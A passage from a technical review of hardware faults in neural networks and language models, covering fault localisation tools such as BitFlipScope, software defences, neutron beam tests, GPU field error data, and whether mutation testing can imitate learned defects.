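LM-Fix needs reference data from before the fault. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) also considers the case where an operator has only the damaged model.

If a clean copy of the model exists, BitFlipScope runs the clean and damaged copies on the same inputs to find the first block where their activations diverge. It then compares the layers in that block, and finally the individual weights in the suspect layer. For a 16-block model, this reduces the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy in every test.

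When there is no clean copy of the model to compare against, BitFlipScope scales each block's contribution to the residual path by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and measures how much the model's loss (its error on questions with known answers) changes. If a block is damaged, strengthening its contribution raises the loss sharply and weakening it lowers the loss. BitFlipScope then removes that block's contribution. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, a bit flip reduced accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 61.0% to 3.2%, and removing the block brought it back to 51.0%. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 3.9% and recovered to 56.0%. The repair recovered 80% to 83% of the lost accuracy.

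Removing a block has the same result whether or not it was damaged, so a false alarm on that block would reduce a healthy LLaMA 3.2 3B from 61% to 51%. Karamat and colleagues report no false alarms in "N independent runs" but give no value for N.

The BitFlipScope tests also used faults that were unusually easy to find, because an attack method selected bits whose flips would do great harm. The tests covered four blocks in each of the two models. All eight attempts succeeded, but that is still compatible with a true success rate of 69%. The paper states that BitFlipScope does not depend on how the bits are chosen. This is true of the procedure, but the signal it looks for depends on how much a flip disturbs the model, and most random flips disturb it very little.

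### Four low-cost measures for language models

Huang and colleagues used the results of their injector LLMFI to propose four protections that need only software changes.

Mixed-precision inference runs the fragile down-projection layers in INT8 and leaves the rest in FP16. It raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on the ARC science questions from 81.76% to 83.01% when a computation fault occurred at the first token, but lowered its fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if faults affect more than 39% of runs on ARC, or 31% on BoolQ. Real fault rates are far lower, so reliability alone does not justify the change.

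Selective checksums protect only the layers that output no more activations than they receive. Huang and colleagues found that this protection recovered 80.04% to 90.31% of the lost accuracy, a share they call coverage. The protected layers account for 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic, which gives an estimate of the overhead relative to full checksums. The extra running time could differ, because language models often take longer to move data than to calculate.

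Dual first-token generation computes the first token twice and starts again if the two results differ. It detected 82.20% of the harmful cases caused by computation faults before or during the first token, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. It mostly missed faults that had corrupted the key-value cache, because both computations then read the same wrong entries.

Dynamic shot inference adds worked examples to the prompt. With ten examples instead of none, Phi's accuracy on ARC under computation faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable. Longer prompts take more computing time, and too many examples can make answers worse. Huang and colleagues leave the question of how many examples to use for future work.

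### Rotating the activations

Liu and Chen developed their defence, Rotated Robustness, after tracing collapses to damaged weights that multiplied an unusually large activation. It spreads that activation over many positions. Let $Q$ be a rotation, a matrix for which $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Then

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

so rotating both the activations and the weights leaves the product unchanged, apart from rounding. If one of 4,096 activations is 8 and the rotation spreads it evenly, each position receives a contribution of size $8/\sqrt{4096} = 0.125$. An error in a single weight then multiplies a contribution of 0.125 from the large activation instead of the full 8.

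In the random-flip trials without a collapse, the highest perplexity on any of the four protected models was 15.52. Protection increased the time to process the prompt by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate each further token by 0.5% to 9.8%. A general-purpose rotation, designed by other researchers to improve quantisation, also prevented every collapse, so the evidence from random faults supports rotation in general more than this particular design. The new design did better under a targeted attack on OPT-125M, where the attacker needed 79 flips instead of 40 to push perplexity above 100.

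Liu and Chen tested only bit flips in the INT8 weights of linear layers. They excluded the quantisation scales, the normalisation weights and the stored data that define the rotation, and do not claim to protect against faults in them.

### When the type of fault changes

Coverage measured for computation faults can drop to zero for memory faults. In the checksum example, suppose a memory fault changes the top-left weight from 1 to 101. The predicted column sums become (611, 10). The first output column becomes 103, 304 and 204, which also adds up to 611 because both calculations use the damaged weight. The check therefore passes, although every number in the column is wrong. Weight sums stored before the fault would reveal the damage, but the selective checksums that Huang and colleagues describe use sums of the activations. Generating the first token twice has the same weakness, because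 a damaged weight can produce the same wrong token both times.

A damaged weight could also undermine FT2. If the damage is present during the first token, FT2 records the oversized values as normal and doubles them to set its limits. Sun and colleagues argue that faulty limits are harmless because a second fault is very unlikely to hit the same layer. This holds for a computation fault, but a damaged weight repeats its error at every token. They exclude this case by assuming that ECC protects memory, and add that safety-critical uses may need full duplication.

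LM-Fix checks a model by running a fixed test text through it. Tahmasivand and colleagues write that it handles faults in arithmetic as well as memory, but they injected faults only into weights. A brief computation fault can change a user's answer and be gone before the test text runs, so the check passes even though the answer was wrong. Karamat and colleagues object that a single fixed text may leave some neurons inactive, which an attacker could exploit. Mixture-of-experts models would be the obvious case to test, since a short text may never reach a damaged expert, but all ten models in the LM-Fix experiments use all their weights for every token.

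The clearest measured example is RADAR, an older defence that Liu and Chen included for comparison. It divides the weights into groups, stores a short signature for each and switches off any group whose signature no longer matches. It gave several models strong early protection against an attacker who flips a few chosen bits. Under random flips at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ per bit, however, all four protected models collapsed in every one of 1,000 trials, while the unprotected models collapsed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials. Each group contains 512 eight-bit weights, so at this rate about 71% of groups have at least one flipped bit. RADAR therefore switched off large parts of the model in response to mostly harmless flips. Liu and Chen caution that this result applies to RADAR under dense random damage, not to its ability to detect faults in general.

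## Checking the results against particle beams and hardware in service

Injection experiments cannot measure how often faults occur in practice, and their results depend on assumptions about what those faults look like. Researchers can use neutron beams and the error records of large data centres to estimate the fault rate and check the assumptions.

### From a probability to a failure rate

To get a failure rate, one multiplies the probability from an injection experiment by the rate at which faults reach the model, and adds up the results for the different types of fault:

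$$\text{failures per hour} = \sum_k R_k \, P(\text{failure}\mid\text{fault of type } k)$$

Here $R_k$ is the hourly rate of type-$k$ faults that get past the hardware's own protection. Engineers usually express such rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours. If faults corrupt a GPU's arithmetic at 500 FIT and 3% of them change the model's decision, the model fails at 15 FIT. On a single GPU, the model would fail about once in 7,600 years, but across 10,000 GPUs there would be a failure about every nine months.

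Injection experiments supply the probability, and a neutron beam can help with the rate. At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. In a beam test, the experimenters count the errors and divide by the fluence, which is the number of neutrons that each square centimetre received. If a device makes 100 errors at a fluence of $10^{11}$ neutrons per square centimetre, its rate at sea level is

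$$\frac{100}{10^{11}} \times 13 \times 10^9 = 13 \text{ FIT}$$

A count of 100 random events has a 95% margin of about 20%, so the true rate probably lies between 11 and 16 FIT.

When a neural network runs in the beam, experimenters see its wrong outputs but not the faults it masked. They therefore measure the fault rate multiplied by the probability that a fault causes a failure, and cannot separate the two. Fault injection measures that probability on its own. Both methods can also measure the share of corrupted outputs that change the model's decision.

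### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. As Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, such standards allow some failures, but manufacturers have to describe how a device fails, quantify the remaining fault rate, and add detection or mitigation where that rate exceeds the budget. The usual target at ASIL D, the strictest level of ISO 26262, is fewer than 10 FIT for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, such as braking for pedestrians.

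A device with 13 FIT would miss that target if every corrupted output violated the goal. If only 27% of the corrupted outputs changed what the car detects, the rate would be 3.5 FIT. However, the target covers the whole system from the camera to the brakes, so the chip is allowed only part of it.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors, systematic errors, and AI outputs that are inadequate even though nothing has broken. A FIT rate from a beam test or an injection experiment does not include these inadequate outputs, because they also appear in the golden run.

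### Neural networks in a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues made the most direct comparison between beam tests and software injection. They exposed two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla K40 and a Tesla V100, to neutrons at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in the UK and at Los Alamos in the US. The K40 ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet, and the V100 ran YOLOv3. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam, not counting restarts. At the flux they report, one hour in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level.

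The beam tests targeted the processor and avoided main memory. On the K40, researchers used a beam only two centimetres wide to miss the memory chips. The V100's memory sits too close to the processor for that, so they tested it only with its error-correcting code (ECC) switched on. The results therefore apply to arithmetic units, control logic, registers and caches, and cannot confirm experiments that flip weights in main memory.

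Crashes and hangs were more common than silent data corruption (SDC) in every configuration. The table shows the share of SDCs that were critical, meaning they changed the detected objects.

| Network and GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3 in FP16, V100 | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3 in FP32, V100 | Not tested | 27% |

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues conclude that ECC removes many harmless corruptions but not the critical ones. It repairs bit flips in registers and caches, which usually corrupt a single number or one line of a matrix product, but not faults in thread scheduling, which can corrupt a whole block. ECC also raised the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it detects a double flip.

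The size of ECC's effect is less clear. The paper states that ECC lowered YOLOv1's rate of silent corruption by 21%. Without ECC, 8 of every 100 corruptions were critical. A 21% reduction would leave 79 corruptions, and 61% of them, or 48, would be critical. ECC has no obvious way of making critical errors six times as common. The numbers are more plausible if ECC lowered the rate to 21% of its earlier level, which would leave about 13 critical errors. Readers cannot check this against the raw counts because the published rates are normalised to protect business information.

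### Reproducing the beam results in software

The same group used a modified version of NVBitFI to inject faults into YOLOv3 on the V100. They made 2,000 injections per number format for each of four fault models: a single bit flip, a single random value, random values across a warp of 32 threads, and zeros across a warp. The table compares the share of silent corruptions that were critical in these injections with the share in the beam. The rounded figures for single flips and for the mixture are calculated from ratios in the paper.

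| Source of the fault | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | About 7% | About 3% |
| One random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four fault models combined | About 24% | About 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The critical share for the mixture was 8.66 times the share for single-bit flips in FP32 and 3.53 times in FP16. The paper's abstract gives 8.66 as the ratio between the beam and single-bit flips, which is nearly the same because the beam and the mixture agree closely. Single-bit flips were also less likely to corrupt the output at all. In FP32, 2.9% did, compared with 25.7% of the injections in the mixture.

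These results are strong evidence that single-bit flips alone understate the severity of real faults for YOLOv3. They are weaker evidence that the mixture of four fault models is realistic, because each model received the same number of injections and the experiment did not measure how often neutrons cause each kind of error. Since the critical share ranges from about 3% to 50% across the four models, some combination of them could match almost any beam result.

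The choice of images could also have improved the match. To keep the number of experiments manageable, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults only on video frames for which the beam had already produced critical errors. Faults are probably more likely to cause critical errors on these frames than on average ones. On randomly chosen frames, all the injected fault models might produce fewer critical errors, so the mixture's share of critical errors could fall below the beam's.

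The factor of 8.66 also comes from one object detector on a V100, a GPU two generations older than the H100. The experiment provides no evidence that multiplying a language model's failure rate by 8.66 would correct it.

### Later beam tests, and faults in a loaded model

In *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, Roquet and colleagues (2024) also combined beam tests with software simulation, this time on vision transformers, newer image networks that use attention as language models do. They tested 12 models on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, with more than 70 hours of neutron beam and more than 600 hours of simulation. They identified the faults most likely to reach the output, then designed a protection called MaxiMals to locate and correct them. It corrected 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running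 time. Because they tuned MaxiMals with experimental data, this result is based on a better-supported fault model than most of the coverage figures for language models, which come from randomly flipped bits.

Beam tests can overstate the natural error rate if they count errors caused by beam damage. When NVIDIA tested a GPU's stacked memory for *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, the intense beam damaged memory cells, which then produced intermittent errors.

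Kučerák and colleagues provide some physical evidence about faults in a stored model. They used a small coil to send electromagnetic pulses into an Intel accelerator stick running three image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of single pulses reduced accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until the model was reloaded. Pulses had the same effect when the device was idle with a model already loaded. Memory faults in software experiments behave the same way. The researchers searched for sensitive positions and pulse settings, so the percentages are not failure rates. The researchers also warn that the results do not predict error rates in service.

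### Injecting below the level of weights and activations

No published calibration for language models is as direct as the one for YOLOv3. Chai and colleagues injected faults at the instruction level on an A100, which is closer to the hardware than injecting them into weights and activations, but they used random bit flips and included no beam test. Their experiments do show which results depend on the level of injection.

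Layer-level experiments, which flip bits in weights and activations, show that the top exponent bit is important and that flipping a low bit is almost always harmless. When bits were flipped in GPU registers instead, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number was still the main cause of silent corruption, with rates of up to 24% in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Flipping one of the lower bits silently corrupted the text less than 1% of the time, but it crashed the program or made it hang in about 17% of runs. The register may hold a memory address, in which a low bit matters as much as a high one. Layer-level experiments therefore seem to identify the right bits for silent errors, but they miss most of the crashes.

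Chai and colleagues also injected up to eight faults per run. The share of runs that failed rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight would cause one with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.217)^8 = 85.9\%$$

Almost all of the increase is therefore expected from faults that act separately. This makes single-fault experiments more useful, because researchers can calculate the combined failure rate for scattered transient faults without testing every number of faults.

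Permanent damage is a different matter. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), mostly at NVIDIA, simulated the logic gates of a modern data-centre GPU for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They held single points in the circuit at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 of the runs ended in silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values among them:

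- 50.7% of the wrong values were zero.
- 48.3% were ordinary numbers with one or more flipped bits.
- 1.0% were infinity or NaN.

Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one flip, and exponent bits flipped less often than mantissa bits. The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 positions, because the GPU handles data in groups. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a whole processor cluster's output.

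Compared with these faults, a random single flip in one activation thus hits the dangerous exponent bits too often and corrupts far too few numbers, two differences that partly offset each other. The many zeros also matter for testing protections, because a range limit does not detect them. A check for NaN and infinity would have caught only about one wrong value in a hundred.

The share of zeros may be lower in a real model. Tung and colleagues set the output memory to zero before each test, so a computation that never ran left a zero. In a running model, that memory could still hold numbers from an earlier calculation. Faults that corrupt a large output also dominate the count, because each wrong value counts separately.

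### Errors that the hardware reports

Errors in working GPUs are spread very unevenly. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers 67.8 million GPU-hours of logs from 10,693 NVIDIA A100 and A40 GPUs in three American supercomputers. The logs record memory errors that ECC corrected or detected, so none of these errors were silent.

On the smallest machine, Delta, only 43 of 849 GPUs had any corrected single-bit errors in more than a year. Of the 173,936 errors, 112,656 (65%) occurred on a single day. Most of the affected GPUs had errors for only one to three weeks, and the group of affected GPUs changed over time. On Perlmutter, the largest machine, 344 of 7,604 GPUs produced all seven million single-bit errors. Errors did not correlate strongly with temperature or power use on any of the machines.

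The bursts point to a local weakness in the memory that repeatedly produces errors, although the logs do not show the physical cause. Independent particle strikes would hit GPUs of the same type at similar rates, and no day would have hundreds of times the average number of errors.

The difference between machines depends greatly on whether one counts individual errors or treats each burst as one event. Polaris, the third machine, had 2,556 times as many uncorrectable errors per GPU per day as Delta, but about eleven times as many events per GPU-hour. Polaris's 39,837 errors occurred in 44 events, and Delta's nine errors in two, which are too few for a reliable rate. Events are the better basis for estimating interruptions, because ECC stops the program once per event, however many errors it detects.

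Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory on Delta was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by mean time between errors. The least reliable component was the GPU System Processor, a small processor that takes over driver tasks from the CPU. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable, and recovery required restarting the whole server. In total, a GPU server on Delta was unavailable for about seven minutes a day. Flipping bits in weights and activations cannot reproduce any of these failures, so the results of such experiments do not predict how often an AI service will go down.

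### Silent corruption and defective chips

Silent errors are harder to count because the hardware does not log them. Two studies from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provide some of the best evidence. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called Aegis, which ran during 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training. Some of its checks compare the results of calculations that training already performs twice. Others use checksums to find suspicious matrix products and then repeat part of the calculation.

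Aegis found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. The average rate was about 514 incidents per billion GPU-hours, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after the operators had begun to remove faulty GPUs.

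Every incident recurred on the same GPU, so Lei and colleagues attribute them to lasting hardware faults rather than cosmic rays. With no transient incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, the rule of three would put the rate of transient silent corruption below about 86 FIT. The real upper limit is higher, because Aegis did not check every operation and tested only a sample of the matrix products.

A lasting fault could cause intermittent errors. On one defective GPU, the researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the problem to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. On another GPU, a single matrix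 unit failed and produced wrong numbers at regular intervals across the output, a pattern similar to those in the circuit simulations.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective ByteDance GPUs. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. When the researchers replayed the calculation that had exposed a defect, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Standard test programs missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds gave no warning either.

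The size of the errors varied just as widely. In matrix multiplication, one GPU's results were off by less than 0.001, while another's were off by thousands. A range limit might catch the large errors but not the small ones. Some errors never appeared as wrong numbers in the model's output. In one case, a corrupted count gave a table the wrong shape, and the program crashed several steps later in a correct line of code.

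The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether memory causes silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because ECC protects memory. Lei and colleagues report one GPU on which a stored 32-bit number changed by a single bit without triggering ECC. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that the single-bit flip used in many experiments does occur in protected memory. Both groups studied ByteDance's training clusters and may have counted some of the same defective GPUs, so adding their counts could count those GPUs twice.

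The next table gives the field data as events per billion GPU-hours. The figure for Meta is a rough estimate from numbers that Zheng and colleagues cite for a training run on 16,000 GPUs. In that run, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and 1.4% of the failures involved silent corruption.

| Source of the data | Type of event | Events per billion GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Delta | Uncorrectable memory error, detected | About 270 |
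| Zhu and colleagues, Perlmutter | Uncorrectable memory error, detected | About 1,700 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Polaris | Uncorrectable memory error, detected | About 3,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, ByteDance | Silent corruption, found by Aegis | About 510 |
| Meta | Silent corruption that interrupted training | About 315 |

These rates cannot simply replace $R$ in the formula at the start. An incident on a defective GPU may involve thousands of wrong numbers, but the probability from an injection experiment usually applies to one wrong number. The formula also assumes that a failure on one run does not make a failure on the next more likely, which is not true of a defective chip.

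### From training clusters to deployed models

Most of this evidence about silent corruption comes from training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on healthy and faulty hardware. NVIDIA says in a conference talk, *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, that the effect of such errors on large-scale training and inference is poorly understood.

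A defective chip remains defective when it is moved from training to serving users, but the errors it makes may change. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that had failed in matrix multiplication. All four made errors in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but their tensor cores gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the formats in which many deployed models run. Lei and colleagues, however, found a GPU whose matrix unit failed on a BF16 instruction. The rate at which a deployed model would trigger such defects is unknown.

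Detection is also harder in deployment. Aegis found 12 of its 18 incidents because training repeats some calculations, for example when it recomputes activations to save memory. Inference does not normally repeat them, so an operator would have to run extra calculations to detect faults this way.

A defective GPU also concentrates errors on the users it serves, whereas random particle strikes spread them across all users. Suppose one GPU in 10,000 is defective and corrupts one answer in 1,000. Averaged over all the GPUs, only one answer in ten million is wrong, but users whose requests go to the defective GPU face a risk 10,000 times higher, possibly for months. Repeating a suspicious calculation on the same GPU may give the same wrong result, so protections that recompute answers are safer if they use a different one. Tests that inject one transient fault per run cannot show that recomputing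 on the same GPU may fail, because the fault is gone before the calculation repeats.

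## Whether injected faults can stand for defects a model has learned

Learned defects, such as a tendency to mistake apples for mushrooms, come from training and are present even on perfect hardware. Software engineers have long put artificial bugs into programs to learn about real ones they haven't found, and several research groups have tried the same with neural networks. This works only if injected faults behave enough like real ones.

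### Injected bugs in ordinary programs

Even in ordinary software, injected faults often do not resemble real bugs. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems using G-SWFIT, which alters program code to imitate common programming mistakes. The systems' regression tests, which developers rerun after changing a program, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. Developers would have fixed such bugs before release, so these faults do not represent the bugs that remain in finished software. The share of unrepresentative faults also varied between files and functions, so the study proposes an automatic filter that removes them before an experiment starts.

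The filter removes faults that are too easy to find. A fault that slips past the tests could still behave unlike a real bug.

Bit flips imitate programming mistakes even less well than altered code does. Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, injected more than 10,000 programming faults into components of ten C and C++ programs and examined the data each component passed back to the rest of the program. The data were wrong in 31.8% of the experiments, and the damage sometimes spanned several megabytes. Most wrong values were off by a small amount, and the flipped bits that hardware-style injectors produce seldom occurred. Natella and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which bit flips inside a program could imitate only the simplest kinds of bug, because many bugs involve several statements.

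### Estimating the bugs that remain

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM used injected bugs to estimate how many real ones a program still contained. Someone hides $S$ known bugs in the program, and testers then find $s$ of them along with $n$ native bugs, the ones that were already there. If the testers find the same share of both kinds, the total number of native bugs is

$$N = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

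Suppose the testers find 80 of 100 seeded bugs and 40 native ones. The 40 should then also be 80% of the native bugs, so the program had about 50 native bugs, and about ten remain.

The estimate goes badly wrong if the seeded bugs are too easy. Suppose 72 of the 100 are so obvious that any test finds them, as in the worst case of the 2013 study. The testers' 80 finds then include these 72 and only 8 of the 28 realistic bugs. Using only the realistic ones gives

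$$N = 40 \times \frac{28}{8} = 140$$

so 100 native bugs remain instead of ten.

Fault seeding requires defects that can be counted and located in the program, a specification of which behaviour is wrong, and native bugs that are as hard to find as the seeded ones. Corrupted weights meet the first two conditions, because each has a row and a column, and a clean copy of the model shows what its value should be. Learned defects do not easily meet any of the three.

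### Counting learned defects and finding their causes

A tester could count 300 defects in an image classifier that gets 300 of 10,000 test photographs wrong. The tester could also count ten defects if the mistakes follow ten patterns, such as confusing two breeds of dog, or a single defect if they all come from a shortage of night-time photographs in the training data. The tester can't infer from any of these counts how many places in the weights need fixing.

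The program that trains the model is a more promising place to look for defects, because it is ordinary code written by people. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested tools that search this code for mistakes such as a poor learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) or the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). They knew one correct fix for each mistake, and for 22 mistakes they searched for other fixes that produced a model at least as accurate as the known fix did. They found an average of 69 alternatives per mistake for the 13 artificial mistakes and 28 for the nine real ones. The alternatives for the real mistakes differed from the known fix in about six settings on average.

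These alternatives strongly affect how well the tools appear to work. The best conventional tool identified 31% of the faulty settings when only the known fix counted as correct, but 61% when the alternatives also counted. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 91%, although it had the advantage of listing five to ten possible causes for each program. Mistakes in training code therefore often have identifiable causes, but what counts as the cause depends on which of many possible fixes one considers.

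Some of the alternative fixes may have replaced the original defect with a different one. Kim and colleagues compared the models' accuracy, but earlier comparisons of compressed language models showed that two models with identical accuracy usually get different questions right. The number of true alternatives is therefore uncertain. Defects are also harder to count, because a repaired model may give as many wrong answers as before, but on other inputs.

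### Competent programmers and coupled faults

Mutation testing uses injected bugs to judge a set of tests. Engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and run the tests on all of these "mutants". A test "kills" a mutant if the test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If the tests kill 80 of 100 mutants, their mutation score is 80%.

This score is useful only if engineers can learn something about real bugs from mutants, and they usually give two reasons to think they can. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so real bugs resemble small changes to correct code. The coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests that catch all simple faults will also catch a large share of complex ones.

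Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that neither hypothesis transfers easily to neural networks. They compare the training algorithm to a programmer, the trained model to the program it writes, and the training data to the tests the program has to pass. The training algorithm follows a fixed procedure, so its mistakes, if it makes any, are unlike a human programmer's. It will never suddenly duplicate a layer or change an activation function, as some mutation tools do.

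The people who prepare training data make mistakes, but these are often not small changes. For example, a biased dataset can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single entry is wrong. It is also unclear what a "nearly correct" model would be. Developers avoid a perfect fit to the training data because it suggests that the model has memorised that data. Even a perfect score on new test data would not prove that the model does what people want.

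The coupling hypothesis requires a distinction between simple and complex faults, which is obvious in code but not in a network. Training the same model again on the same data can produce very different weights, even without a mutation. A single training step can alter many weights slightly, while changing one neuron may have a large effect or none, depending on the neuron.

Panichella and Liem make a conceptual argument and report no experiment. Their point about specifications is most persuasive for open-ended behaviour. When a task has an agreed answer, such as solving a mathematics problem or labelling a photograph of a bus, a tester can recognise many mistakes without a complete specification. Coupling could also exist in practice even if nobody can define a simple fault. Researchers can test for it by measuring whether the inputs that expose mutants also expose real faults.

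### Mistakes injected before or after training

Two early tools, MuNN and DeepMutation, both from 2018, inject faults into trained networks. MuNN deletes neurons, replaces activation functions and changes weights or biases (constants added to a neuron's weighted sum). DeepMutation makes similar changes and can also inject mistakes before training, for example by mislabelling some of the data. A later version, DeepMutation++, can also alter networks that process sequences.

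*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) injects only mistakes made before training. Its 24 kinds of change, which include mislabelling data, lowering the learning rate and removing an activation function, are derived from interviews and from problems that developers reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub. After making a change, DeepCrime trains the model again, so the injected mistake affects what the model learns, as a real one would.

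In Panichella and Liem's comparison, both approaches have a drawback. Altering trained weights fits the usual form of mutation testing, because it changes the program and leaves the tests alone, but it does not resemble the mistakes that arise in training. Mislabelling training data is a more realistic mistake, but in their comparison it counts as a change to the tests, not the program.

Yu and colleagues compared these four tools with a list of ten kinds of model failure from earlier research, such as poor data and badly chosen loss functions. For each kind, at least one tool could inject something similar. But they compared only categories, and two faults in the same category can affect a model in very different ways.

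Training every mutant is also slow. In a comparison on a small digit classifier, mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. Almost no one could train hundreds of faulty copies of a large language model.

### How closely the imitations match real mistakes

The seeding estimate assumes that injected and native faults are equally hard to detect. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that anyone can ensure this for an image network, and ask whether changing a weight is equivalent to failing to learn some feature of the world.

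Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured the resemblance for 86 real mistakes, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. Each came with a corrected version. They trained the faulty and the corrected version five times each, and used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to inject faults into the corrected one. For every test input $t$, they then calculated how often a faulty model got it wrong when the corrected model got it right. If this share is $m_t$ for a mutant and $r_t$ for the real mistake, the overlap between the two is

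$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, r_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, r_t)}$$

Suppose three inputs expose the mutant with frequencies of 1, 0.4 and 0, and the real mistake with frequencies of 0.6, 0.4 and 1. The smaller value for each input adds up to 1.0 and the larger to 2.4, so the overlap is 1.0 / 2.4, or about 0.42. An overlap of 1 would mean that each input exposes both faults equally often.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest typical overlap for 64 of the 86 mistakes, with ties counted in its favour. But the overlap was low for both tools. The median was between about 0.15 and 0.25 for DeepCrime, depending on the kind of change, and always below 0.20 for DeepMutation++. Retraining the model, as DeepCrime does, thus produces more realistic faults, but models with these faults still mostly fail on different inputs from models with the real mistake, or fail on the same inputs at different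 rates.

Differences in severity explain part of the low overlap. If a real mistake causes 100 wrong answers and a mutant causes 10, the overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if all 10 are among the 100. DeepMutation++ discards mutants that fall below a quality threshold, and DeepCrime avoids mutants that are trivial to detect, so the mutants from both tools tend to be mild.

In a later paper, *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) separated the size of a change from its direction. They trained a second network to predict how a mistake made before training would alter a model's weights, then applied the predicted changes without retraining the model. As a control, they applied random changes of the same overall size. The table gives the median overlap with real mistakes in 12 small classifiers.

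| Method | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Predicted weight changes | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes of the same size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Random changes did almost as well as DeepCrime, even though DeepCrime retrains the model with a realistic mistake. Much of the overlap may therefore come from doing the right amount of damage. The evidence is limited, because the study used only 12 classifiers, and every method scored zero on two of them because their test sets were too small or repetitive. Only the advantage of the predicted changes over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant.

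The collections of real mistakes are also imperfect. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five such collections and found 305 suitable for study. Only 15.4% met their conditions for realism, and they could reproduce the faults in only 54% of cases. The number of usable faults also depends on how strict the selection criteria are. From one collection of 58 faults, Ahmed and colleagues used 25, while Kim and colleagues kept nine.

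A more basic limitation is that these measurements count only inputs that the corrected model gets right. They show how well an injected mistake imitates one that somebody has already found and fixed. They leave out the wrong answers that the corrected model still gives, which are the learned defects that a seeding estimate would have to count.

### Traces of a defect in the weights

Some evidence suggests that learned behaviour leaves detectable traces in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on faulty data had systematically different weights and biases from models trained on good data. They also cite work on image generators in which changing the weights in a certain direction altered the output in an interpretable way. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) point out in *MuFF* that changing a trained model's weights can sometimes repair it.

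Changing a single weight can ruin a language model, but this is weaker evidence that defects are localised than it seems, because it shows only that the model depends on that weight, not that a mistake is stored there. Likewise, an edit to the model can correct a wrong answer without changing its cause, just as a programmer can hide a bug by adjusting its result in a later function.

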